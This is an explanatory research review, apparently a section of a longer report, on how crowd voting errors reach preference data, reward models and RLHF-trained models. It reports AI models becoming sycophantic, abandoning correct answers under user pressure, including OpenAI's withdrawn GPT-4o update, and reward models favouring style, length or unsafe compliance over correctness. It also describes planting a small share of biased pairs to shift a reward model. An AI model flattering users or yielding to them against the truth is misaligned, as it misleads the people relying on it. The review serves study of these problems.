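**Weak moderation** as an explanation for errors fits the good result for history, but Stack Overflow has plenty of moderation and still did badly on security. Its trusted users can edit or delete other people's answers, but they wrote some of the insecure code themselves. The result probably depends on whether moderators look for the particular mistake. Forums can also do reasonably well without expert supervision. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) checked the advice on two forums where parents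 answer each other's questions. Medical reference works at least partly contradicted only 16% of the advice on one forum and 6% on the other, and supported about half. Farrell, a librarian, judged the advice alone and did not look at votes, but if little of the advice is wrong, voters have few chances to promote a bad answer.

The evidence therefore best supports a narrower claim than the four conditions suggest. Shared errors are likely when a bad answer brings a quick, visible benefit and hides its harm. Home canning would be a good test. Boiling jars of green beans seals them, and the beans look and taste fine, but boiling water is not hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, a rare and sometimes fatal form of food poisoning. If the claim is right, a cooking forum's votes should be less reliable on how to can green beans than on how to stop a sauce from splitting, unless enough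 readers already know the danger.

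## How much of the crowd's error reaches preference data and reward models?

If a cooking forum votes for an unsafe way to can green beans, the mistake has to get into a reward model before it can affect a chatbot. This depends partly on the labels, because the winning answers across many preference pairs must share something that the losing answers lack. It also depends on what the reward model learns from those labels. Because the model is given only the text of the answers, it may learn the mistake, miss it, or learn something that often accompanies it, such as a confident tone. Researchers have measured both stages, but mostly for style and much less for correctness.

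### What wins on Reddit and Arena

A preference pair doesn't record why people voted as they did. Researchers used to guess at reasons, such as politeness or humour, and test them one at a time. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, introduced a method that finds the candidate reasons in the data. They first released it in October 2025 and later presented it at the ICLR conference. It works in three steps:

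1. Find how the answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the team subtracts one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each list of differences from a handful of features. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair, so each feature tends to settle on one recognisable difference. A feature's value is positive if the first answer shows more of it and negative if the second does.
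2. Describe each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The team keeps the description only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values.
3. Test whether the feature goes with winning. The team fits a logistic regression to the votes:

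P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. The regression includes length because voters often favour longer answers, and without it the estimated effects of some features would mostly reflect length.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the first answer's predicted win rate when it shows more of the feature, minus its predicted win rate when the second answer does. They shuffled the order of the answers, so the two rates should add up to about 100%. A change of +10 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time. The last column of the table shows the converted rates.

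| Source | The answer … | Change in win rate | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 65.5% |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 55% |
| Reddit | is definitive and unqualified | +8 | 54% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |
| Reddit | is a joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 51.5% |
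| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 59.5% |
| Arena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 39.5% |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |

The Reddit rows come from SHP-2, the larger version of the Stanford dataset. They include only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, so these are fairly firm majorities.

Most of the effects on Reddit are small. A win rate of 54% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of only 0.16. Some other features also point the opposite way. A brief reply with no substance lowers the win rate by 12 points, and general advice instead of a personal anecdote raises it by 7, so the +10 doesn't show that Reddit's voters simply prefer stories to advice. The feature descriptions are also approximate, because a few words can't capture everything a feature responds to.

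The features most relevant to shared error are the definitive tone (+8) and the related habit of leaving out measurements, exact data and external links (+7). Both make an answer harder to check. But people who know a subject well can often give a definite answer, so part of the +8 may reward knowledge. Cautionary or corrective advice neither gained nor lost.

The method can't settle this because it was not designed to detect correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, but kept doubtful cases. They reasoned that correctness might largely determine the votes on such questions and that embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their results therefore show what voters prefer when there is often no single right answer, and provide little evidence about insecure code.

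The results are also correlational. Replies with slang may win more often because experienced members use more of it, in which case rewriting a reply in slang would not gain it any votes. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it influenced the voters.

The largest effect on Arena is also the hardest to classify. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one chatbot declines a toxic or sexual request, the other complies, and voters overwhelmingly choose the one that complies. Developers may have good reasons not to want chatbots to comply, but the voters asked for the content and received it, so their votes reflect a disagreement about what a chatbot should do, not a false belief.

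The team compared the datasets directly by having a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each on the same list of features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of annotators' choices. Reddit voters favoured answers that take a critical stance and stress harms, which fits the harshness of the site's relationship forums. Annotators for another dataset, Community Alignment, disliked such answers. Combining datasets could therefore cancel some biases, but only where the datasets are biased in opposite directions.

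A larger study with a different method also found that votes correlate with style. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, which removes the advantage of appearing in a busy thread. A language model scored a sample of 3,600 answers for logic, emotional appeal and expressiveness. Answers with more votes tended to score higher for emotional appeal and expressiveness, and slightly lower for explicit reasoning.

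Answers that don't explain their reasoning can still be right, so preferring them is not evidence of error. The preference may also be specific to forums. When 100 annotators were shown real forum answers alongside AI-written ones, they chose the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse in 60% of comparisons, even though the AI answers emphasized explicit logic more.

### Do voters notice unsupported claims?

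Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that a confident style also hides mistakes, which makes a preference for that style more damaging. One group of online workers rated 900 texts, mostly from language models of the time, on a scale of 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

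The team then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously and collected another 1,500 texts. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves and compared their error counts with the workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, but the workers reported more. The workers shared this error, with tone pushing their judgments away from the truth in a consistent direction. The researchers acknowledge that they were not a neutral panel, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

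Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, but that people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

The newer data from Movva and colleagues suggest that the preference for confidence depends on the subject, with people wanting a committed answer about practical matters and a balanced one about politics. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers the win rate by 14 points. In PRISM, where participants often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion lowers it by 8 points, and declining to express any opinion lowers it by 14.

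According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. They also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. The later results from Reddit differ, probably because its voters are mostly bystanders.

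*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence on unsupported claims. The team added a section to the Arena website for chatbots that search the web and cite what they find, and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025. They then added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with winning. Longer answers did better (coefficient 0.33), as did answers with more citations (0.21).

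The team then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into separate claims, read the web page cited for each one, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters apparently gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for one that supported the claim. Some irrelevant citations led to pages on loosely related topics, and others were attached to claims that differed subtly from the page's content.

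Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes in either direction. Ideally they would have reduced an answer's votes, but the sample may be too small to show this. The analysis is correlational, and a claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true. For preference data, the problem is that the labels contain little information about whether a citation is genuine. Training a reward model on them would push it somewhat toward scoring answers higher for adding citations, but hardly at all toward favoring accurate ones.

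Voters also favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. This may not be poor judgment. When the team read rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or unsuitable for questions about current events.

Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the winning answer as the correct one, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the remaining 32% could include both errors and differences in taste.

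### What reward models learn from the labels

A reward model can inherit only the errors it can predict from the text. Movva and colleagues trained one on each of their datasets and measured how well it predicted unseen votes by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Reddit's votes were the most predictable of the five main datasets, at 0.83, compared with 0.72 for Arena. The plain-language features reached only 0.72 on Reddit, so they don't account for about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing there. That third could include good judgment about content as well as mistakes.

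Reward models that developers use vary widely in how closely they follow votes. *DualEval* (2026) tested two on Arena comparisons that had a clear winner. A publicly available model picked the winner in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons, while a proprietary one picked it in 74% and 88%. The more accurately a reward model predicts votes, the more of the voters' shared errors it can pass on, because a model that barely predicts votes can't have learned much of the voters' taste, including their mistakes.

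The clearest case of a reward model inheriting an unwanted preference comes from Arena. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. It scored 8.9%, when random guessing would score 25%. The model had evidently learned the voters' preference for unsafe answers. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the relevant pairs raised the score to 46.2%, which links the low score to those votes. A reward model can therefore inherit a consistent preference from a crowd, though this one was not a factual mistake.

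The evidence on formatting is more detailed. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, made otherwise identical copies without it, and recorded which version each reward model scored higher. An unbiased model should score each version higher about half the time. One of the models, FsfairX, was trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs that includes SHP. The table compares its results with its training data.

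| Feature | Chosen answers with it | Rejected answers with it | Reward model prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15% |

The model's preference has the same direction as the labels in all six rows. The differences in the training data are small, yet the model almost always chooses the version with bold text. The effect of bold text on the score could still be small, since even a tiny difference settles the choice every time when two answers are otherwise identical. In an ordinary pair, differences in content could easily outweigh the bold text.

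Other models fit the pattern less well. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues write that the Zephyr model's biases also match its training data, but their figures only partly support this. Zephyr prefers answers with exclamation marks 72% of the time, although exclamation marks are slightly more common in the rejected answers in its data. It also prefers answers without bold text, although bold text is slightly more common in the chosen ones. A reward model's biases may come partly from the language model it was built on, so we can't safely infer them from the labels alone.

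The same team ran an experiment that can separate the two influences. They started with a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs and removed every pair that contained the feature they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same answer without it, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
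|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 planted pairs. So even a mistake confined to a small part of a large dataset could affect the reward model, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might never notice it.

But the experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. Bold text is obvious, every planted pair favoured it, and the team had removed any pairs that could have taught the opposite. Real crowd errors are less consistent. On Stack Overflow, votes for insecure code are mixed with votes for secure code, so a model would have to learn what the insecure answers have in common. It might learn this for code that accepts any identity certificate, because such code uses only a few standard phrases. A misleading claim about a company's prospects would be much harder to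 recognise. The 0.7% figure is therefore best read as the amount needed under ideal conditions.

### Do reward models prefer correct answers?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) that tests a reward model's agreement with people and its correctness separately. One part contains 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and the team drew pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Since the same model wrote both, the reward model can't choose between them by favouring one chatbot's style.

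The best reward model in 2024, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 67% of the human votes and picked the correct answer in 69% of the checkable pairs. It did well in mathematics (79%) and general knowledge (77%), but poorly in science (59%). Several other models did little better than guessing in some subjects. In coding, internLM2-7B-Reward chose the working program over the broken one only 44% of the time.

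Answer length may partly explain this. Frick and colleagues included a deliberately naive scorer that considers only how long an answer is. It picked the correct program in 31% of coding pairs, so the longer program was usually the broken one. Voters tend to favour longer answers, and a reward model that learned this preference from them would tend to pick the broken program in these pairs. That this happened to internLM2-7B-Reward is only a guess, because the benchmark doesn't trace errors to their source.

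Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to choose training examples for the same small language model, then collected 12,190 Arena votes on the nine resulting versions. A reward model's agreement with human votes was a better predictor of its version's ranking than the reward model's accuracy on checkable answers. Their explanation is that "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align".

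The coding results illustrate this. The version trained with internLM2-7B-Reward received an Arena rating of 1204. The version trained with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the reward model with the best coding score (74%), received 1200, and the margins of error overlap. Most Arena visitors don't ask for programs like those in the test, so they had little chance to notice the difference. A developer who chose a reward model by these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that was much better at recognising working code. However, average accuracy on checkable answers also predicted the Arena ranking fairly well, and nine models are too few for precise comparisons.

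PPE is still in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes both parts among its tests, along with JudgeBench, another set of pairs labelled by objective correctness.

Other recent checks use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their results vary by reward model. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) counted how often a reward model scored a wrong solution above the correct reference solution. The original version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B made this error in more than 12% of cases, though an updated version improved substantially. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward made it in only 2.76% of cases on a harder set of problems. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that its reward model's scores for correct and incorrect GSM8K answers overlapped substantially. The researchers had to discard pairs in which the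 correct answer didn't score at least two points higher than the incorrect one.

These failures show that a high reward is weak evidence of a correct answer, even where correctness is easy to define. They are not evidence that the models learned their errors from a crowd. A reward model may score a wrong solution highly because it can't do the arithmetic, and there is no sign that voters prefer wrong sums. To attribute a mistake to the votes, researchers would have to show that voters made the same mistake and that the model would not have made it without training on those votes.

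### The missing experiment

The share of a real crowd error that passes into a reward model is still unknown. None of these studies trains a reward model on votes from a subject where the crowd is known to err and then scores it against outcomes or an expert standard. Movva and colleagues excluded most questions that have correct answers, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deliberately introduced the bias they studied. PPE measures correctness, but the reward models it tests were trained on many kinds of data.

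Stack Overflow's advice on encrypted connections would be a good subject for the experiment, because the flaws are well understood and insecure answers are common. Researchers would collect threads with at least one secure and one insecure answer to the same question, and have security experts grade the answers without seeing the votes. They would first check that voters favour the insecure answer in clearly more than half of the pairs, after allowing for age, because otherwise there would be no shared error to inherit. They would then train three reward models from the same starting model: one on the votes for these pairs, one on the experts' grades for the same pairs, and one on votes from unrelated programming threads. The model trained on grades would show whether a reward model can learn to recognise the flaws at all. The model trained on unrelated threads would serve as the control,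 since it would pick up the site's general taste but not its votes on security. The measure would be how often the insecure answer wins in threads kept out of training:

inherited share = (e_votes − e_control) / (e_crowd − e_control)

Here e_crowd is the percentage of pairs in which the insecure answer has more votes. The other two terms are the percentages in which the insecure answer gets the higher score from the model trained on the security votes and from the control model, respectively. Suppose the crowd prefers the insecure answer in 65% of pairs, the vote-trained model in 60% and the control in 45%. The inherited share is then (60 − 45)/(65 − 45), or 75%. A result near zero would mean that training on the votes had added little error, and a result above 100% would mean that the model preferred insecure answers more often than the crowd did.

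The main difficulty is finding enough pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, each percentage would have a margin of error of about three points, and the ratio would be less certain. The 2019 study identified only 644 insecure answers, and many of their threads probably contain no secure alternative. Researchers would need to cover more programming languages and probably use software to detect the common flaws, with experts checking a sample.

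Testing the models on pairs of answers that are identical except for the flaw, as in the formatting experiment, would also help. Insecure answers on Stack Overflow are often shorter and simpler than secure ones. A model that scores the insecure answer higher only when it is shorter has learned to favor short answers, which a developer could correct without having a security expert regrade any answers. The model has learned the mistake itself if it still scores the insecure answer higher when the two are equally long and simple.

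## Does training make an inherited error larger?

A language model trained on reward scores can give a popular wrong answer more often than voters chose it. If 60% of voters prefer a wrong answer, the trained model may give that answer 90% of the time, even though the reward model learned only the 60/40 split. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They were studying sycophancy, but their main result applies to any property an answer can have.

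### How training reweights answers

Reinforcement learning raises the reward, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The best possible compromise between the two is:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives this answer, π_β(y | x) is the probability after training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, and it is large when the penalty is weak. Z(x) is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

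Suppose a question has a popular wrong answer and a less popular right one, and the starting model gives each half the time. If 60% of voters prefer the wrong answer, the Bradley–Terry score gap is ln(1.5), so training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power β. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, as often as voters choose it. At β = 5, the odds are 7.6 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer 88% of the time.

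The table shows how often the wrong answer appears from different starting points. The last column is for best-of-N sampling with N = 4, which generates four answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

| Starting model gives the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 7% | 37% | 4% |
| 10% of the time | 14% | 46% | 87% | 34% |
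| 50% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% | 94% |

A model that rarely makes the mistake to begin with is therefore partly protected, though not under strong pressure.

With best-of-4 sampling, the user sees the right answer only if all four samples are right, which happens 0.5⁴ or about 6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, the user sees the wrong answer. Even a 51% majority would produce this result, because selection depends only on which score is higher. But this assumes that all wrong answers get one score and all right answers another. If the scores within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the user sees the wrong answer only about 60% of the time with four samples and about 72% with 64.

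Shapira and colleagues' general rule covers any number of answers. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour of interest and 0 for the rest. Then:

change in the behaviour's probability = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z(x)

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive. This happens if answers that show the behaviour have above-average weights exp(β × r). In the example at β = 5, if the right answer scores zero, the covariance is 1.65 and Z is 4.30. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a rise of 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

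The condition is simpler when β is small. The weight exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so the behaviour grows if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. The predicted change is β × p × (1 − p) × the gap between the two averages, where p is the behaviour's starting probability. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.10, which matches the rise from 50% to 60%. At β = 5 it gives 0.51, which would push the probability past 100%, so the approximation no longer works.

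Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the averages. Suppose every wrong answer scores 1, while right answers score 0 except for 5% that are so well written that they score 3. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows a counterexample in the paper. Wrong answers have the higher average, and at β = 1 their share rises from 50% to 58%. At β = 2 it falls to 26%, because the few excellent answers now receive most of the weight. In the same way, a few very persuasive wrong answers could raise the share of wrong answers even if right answers scored higher on average.

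### How strong is the pressure in practice?

Developers usually set β well above 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report typical penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.1, which correspond to β between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and at β = 10 the ideal trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Real training approximates this ideal, and the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores.

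Some algorithms, such as the one in *WorldPM*, also remove information about the size of the majority by dividing scores by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two kinds of answer, each with a consistent score, a 51% majority then changes the model as much as a 90% majority does.

Training amplifies the majority's choice whether or not it is right. If 60 people chose the better answer and 40 carelessly chose the worse one, the model goes from 50% right to 88% right by the same arithmetic. Slocum and colleagues point out that some exaggeration of the majority works like taking a vote in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's annotator data, where raters disagree with each other 37% of the time and much of the disagreement is probably noise. They object to exaggeration where people differ in their values. If 55% of people would reduce income inequality by raising the minimum wage and the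 rest favour other policies, a model that recommends the minimum wage 99% of the time misrepresents them. Amplification is therefore useful against random error, harmful with a shared error, and misleading about a disagreement over values. Reducing it in all three cases would also make the model worse at correcting random error.

The starting model can matter more than the votes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case, "preference collapse", in which the starting model nearly always gives one of two answers and training can hardly change this. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time and 60% of voters prefer the right one. At β = 1, the trained model still gives the wrong answer 98.5% of the time. Some popular mistakes in a finished model may therefore come from the text it first learned from and remain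 despite the votes.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Whether training increases sycophancy depends on how the reward model scores answers that agree with a mistaken user compared with answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, the gap between the two average scores equals the average log-odds that voters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

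Training can make a model less sycophantic even when agreeing answers win most of the votes. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correction with 60% of the vote, and the other 10% are so bad that they get 1%. Agreeing answers receive 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so mild training on these votes would make the model slightly less sycophantic. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes poorly, this prediction is reliable only when the voters' bias is large compared with the errors in the fit.

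The team tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user tells the model that its first answer doesn't seem right. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

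On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest has nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

The team then tested whether the tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They sampled N answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is partly expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and pick the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers that other models had been instructed to write, and it still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in ordinary answers.

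These results also mean that the reward favoured the correction on 60–70% of prompts, where optimisation should help. The net effect depends on the size of the gaps and the kinds of prompt users send. In the one pair of models the team compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

The 30–40% figure is approximate for other reasons too. Answers written to support someone tend to sound warmer and more certain, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so part of the measured preference may be for style. A few prompts, such as one about the model's favourite colour, contain no false belief to correct. In one of the published templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and it is unclear whether prompts made from it count towards the total.

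The theorems on training assume unlimited votes, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also assume the model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. The theorem on best-of-N sampling needs fewer assumptions because it describes the selection procedure itself.

Shapira and colleagues also offer two possible explanations for the tilt towards agreement. People may reward support and reassurance, as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data suggested, or they may share the user's misconception. A person who rates answers to their own question is especially likely to share it, so the team conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by other people. If so, Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks should carry a greater risk of sycophancy than forum votes, most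 of which come from bystanders. The conjecture fits the experiments in which people rated a chatbot higher for siding with them in a real conflict, but nobody has trained models on the two kinds of rating and compared them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which user approval may have had this effect is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. They began restoring the previous version on Monday.

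The update included an extra reward signal from thumbs ratings, new ways of using memory, and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had given a simpler explanation, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

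An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined reward is 0.13 higher for the honest answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.08 higher for the flattering one. At β = 10, a model that started out flattering half the time would flatter 21% of the time under the first set of weights and 69% under the second.

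OpenAI's checks failed partly because one of them also relied on users' approval. In a trial before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if training had taught it to win their approval. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

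The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' theory but does not test it. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

### Are models more sycophantic after training on preferences?

Open models allow a more direct check, because some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares these copies for three model families on three tests of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

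This is good evidence that preference training does not always make sycophancy worse. It is weaker evidence about human votes, because preference data for open models often comes from other AI models. The example answers were also partly written by AI models that had been trained on preferences, so approval could have influenced the models before their own preference training. The team also ran a preliminary check on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose forum answers scored lower on their internal measure of sycophancy than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data of all three families.

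*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same models. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Despite this difference in size, both papers found that on questions with a correct answer, preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give way and Tülu 3 slightly less likely.

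The preference data for OLMo 3 shows no obvious cause. Blank and colleagues had an AI model check every pair, and the chosen answers agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 11% of the time.

The difference came from which model had written the answers. In about half of the data, a large model had written all the chosen answers and a small one all the rejected answers, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. When the researchers swapped the labels in this half and trained on it, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

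A developer could therefore remove every pair with a visible mistake and still train the model to make that mistake. Votes on human answers might carry a similar hidden signal if the people who write popular answers differ in other ways from those who write unpopular ones. This is speculation, because the experiments used only AI writers.

Part of the disagreement about when sycophancy begins also comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model was already swayed by a wrong claim in the question before it had any training as an assistant. Backing down from an answer because the user objected was largely absent at that point but appeared in every later version. So later training seems to teach models to back down, though not always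 during the preference stage.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a reason to expect less damage from wrong votes. In their study, the votes come from a language model rather than from people. The model answers the same mathematics problem 16 times, and training rewards whichever final answer it gives most often, right or wrong. Such training often improves accuracy nearly as much as training on the correct answers does, even though rewarding wrong answers would seem to entrench them.

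Their explanation is that a wrong label does little damage unless many wrong labels change the model's parameters in the same direction. For each problem, training calculates a direction in which to change the parameters, then adds up the directions for a whole batch of problems before updating the model. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to any one problem came from that problem's own label.

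Unrelated errors largely cancel because they push the model's update in different directions. If each push has a length of 1, 100 unrelated ones typically sum to a length of about 10, while 100 in the same direction sum to 100. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that don't. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 30% flipped, it has the same direction but is 40% as long.

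The researchers checked this by measuring the cosine between the expected update under each reward and the update under correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training moves the model away from the correct answers. In the "shared rule" rows, the researchers marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

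| Reward | Wrong labels | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Model's own majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

Values slightly above 1 are sampling error. About 31% of the labels were wrong in both cases, but random flips left the update's direction intact, while flips that followed a shared rule turned it slightly more than 90 degrees from the correct direction. The learned reward model fell slightly but measurably short because it gives higher scores to certain kinds of answer on every problem.

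Training the model on its own majority answers corrected some mistakes. Of 66 hard problems that it usually got wrong at first and did not train on, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 training steps. But on the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of its majority answer rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with this training, compared with 84.5% after training on correct labels. The runs were short and used one small Qwen model, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

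The arithmetic of adding up errors should also apply to human votes, because it doesn't depend on where the labels come from. But the finding that the errors are unrelated is about one model's mistakes in mathematics, so it does not carry over. Wilson and colleagues expect errors not to cancel out in subjects with widely shared misconceptions.

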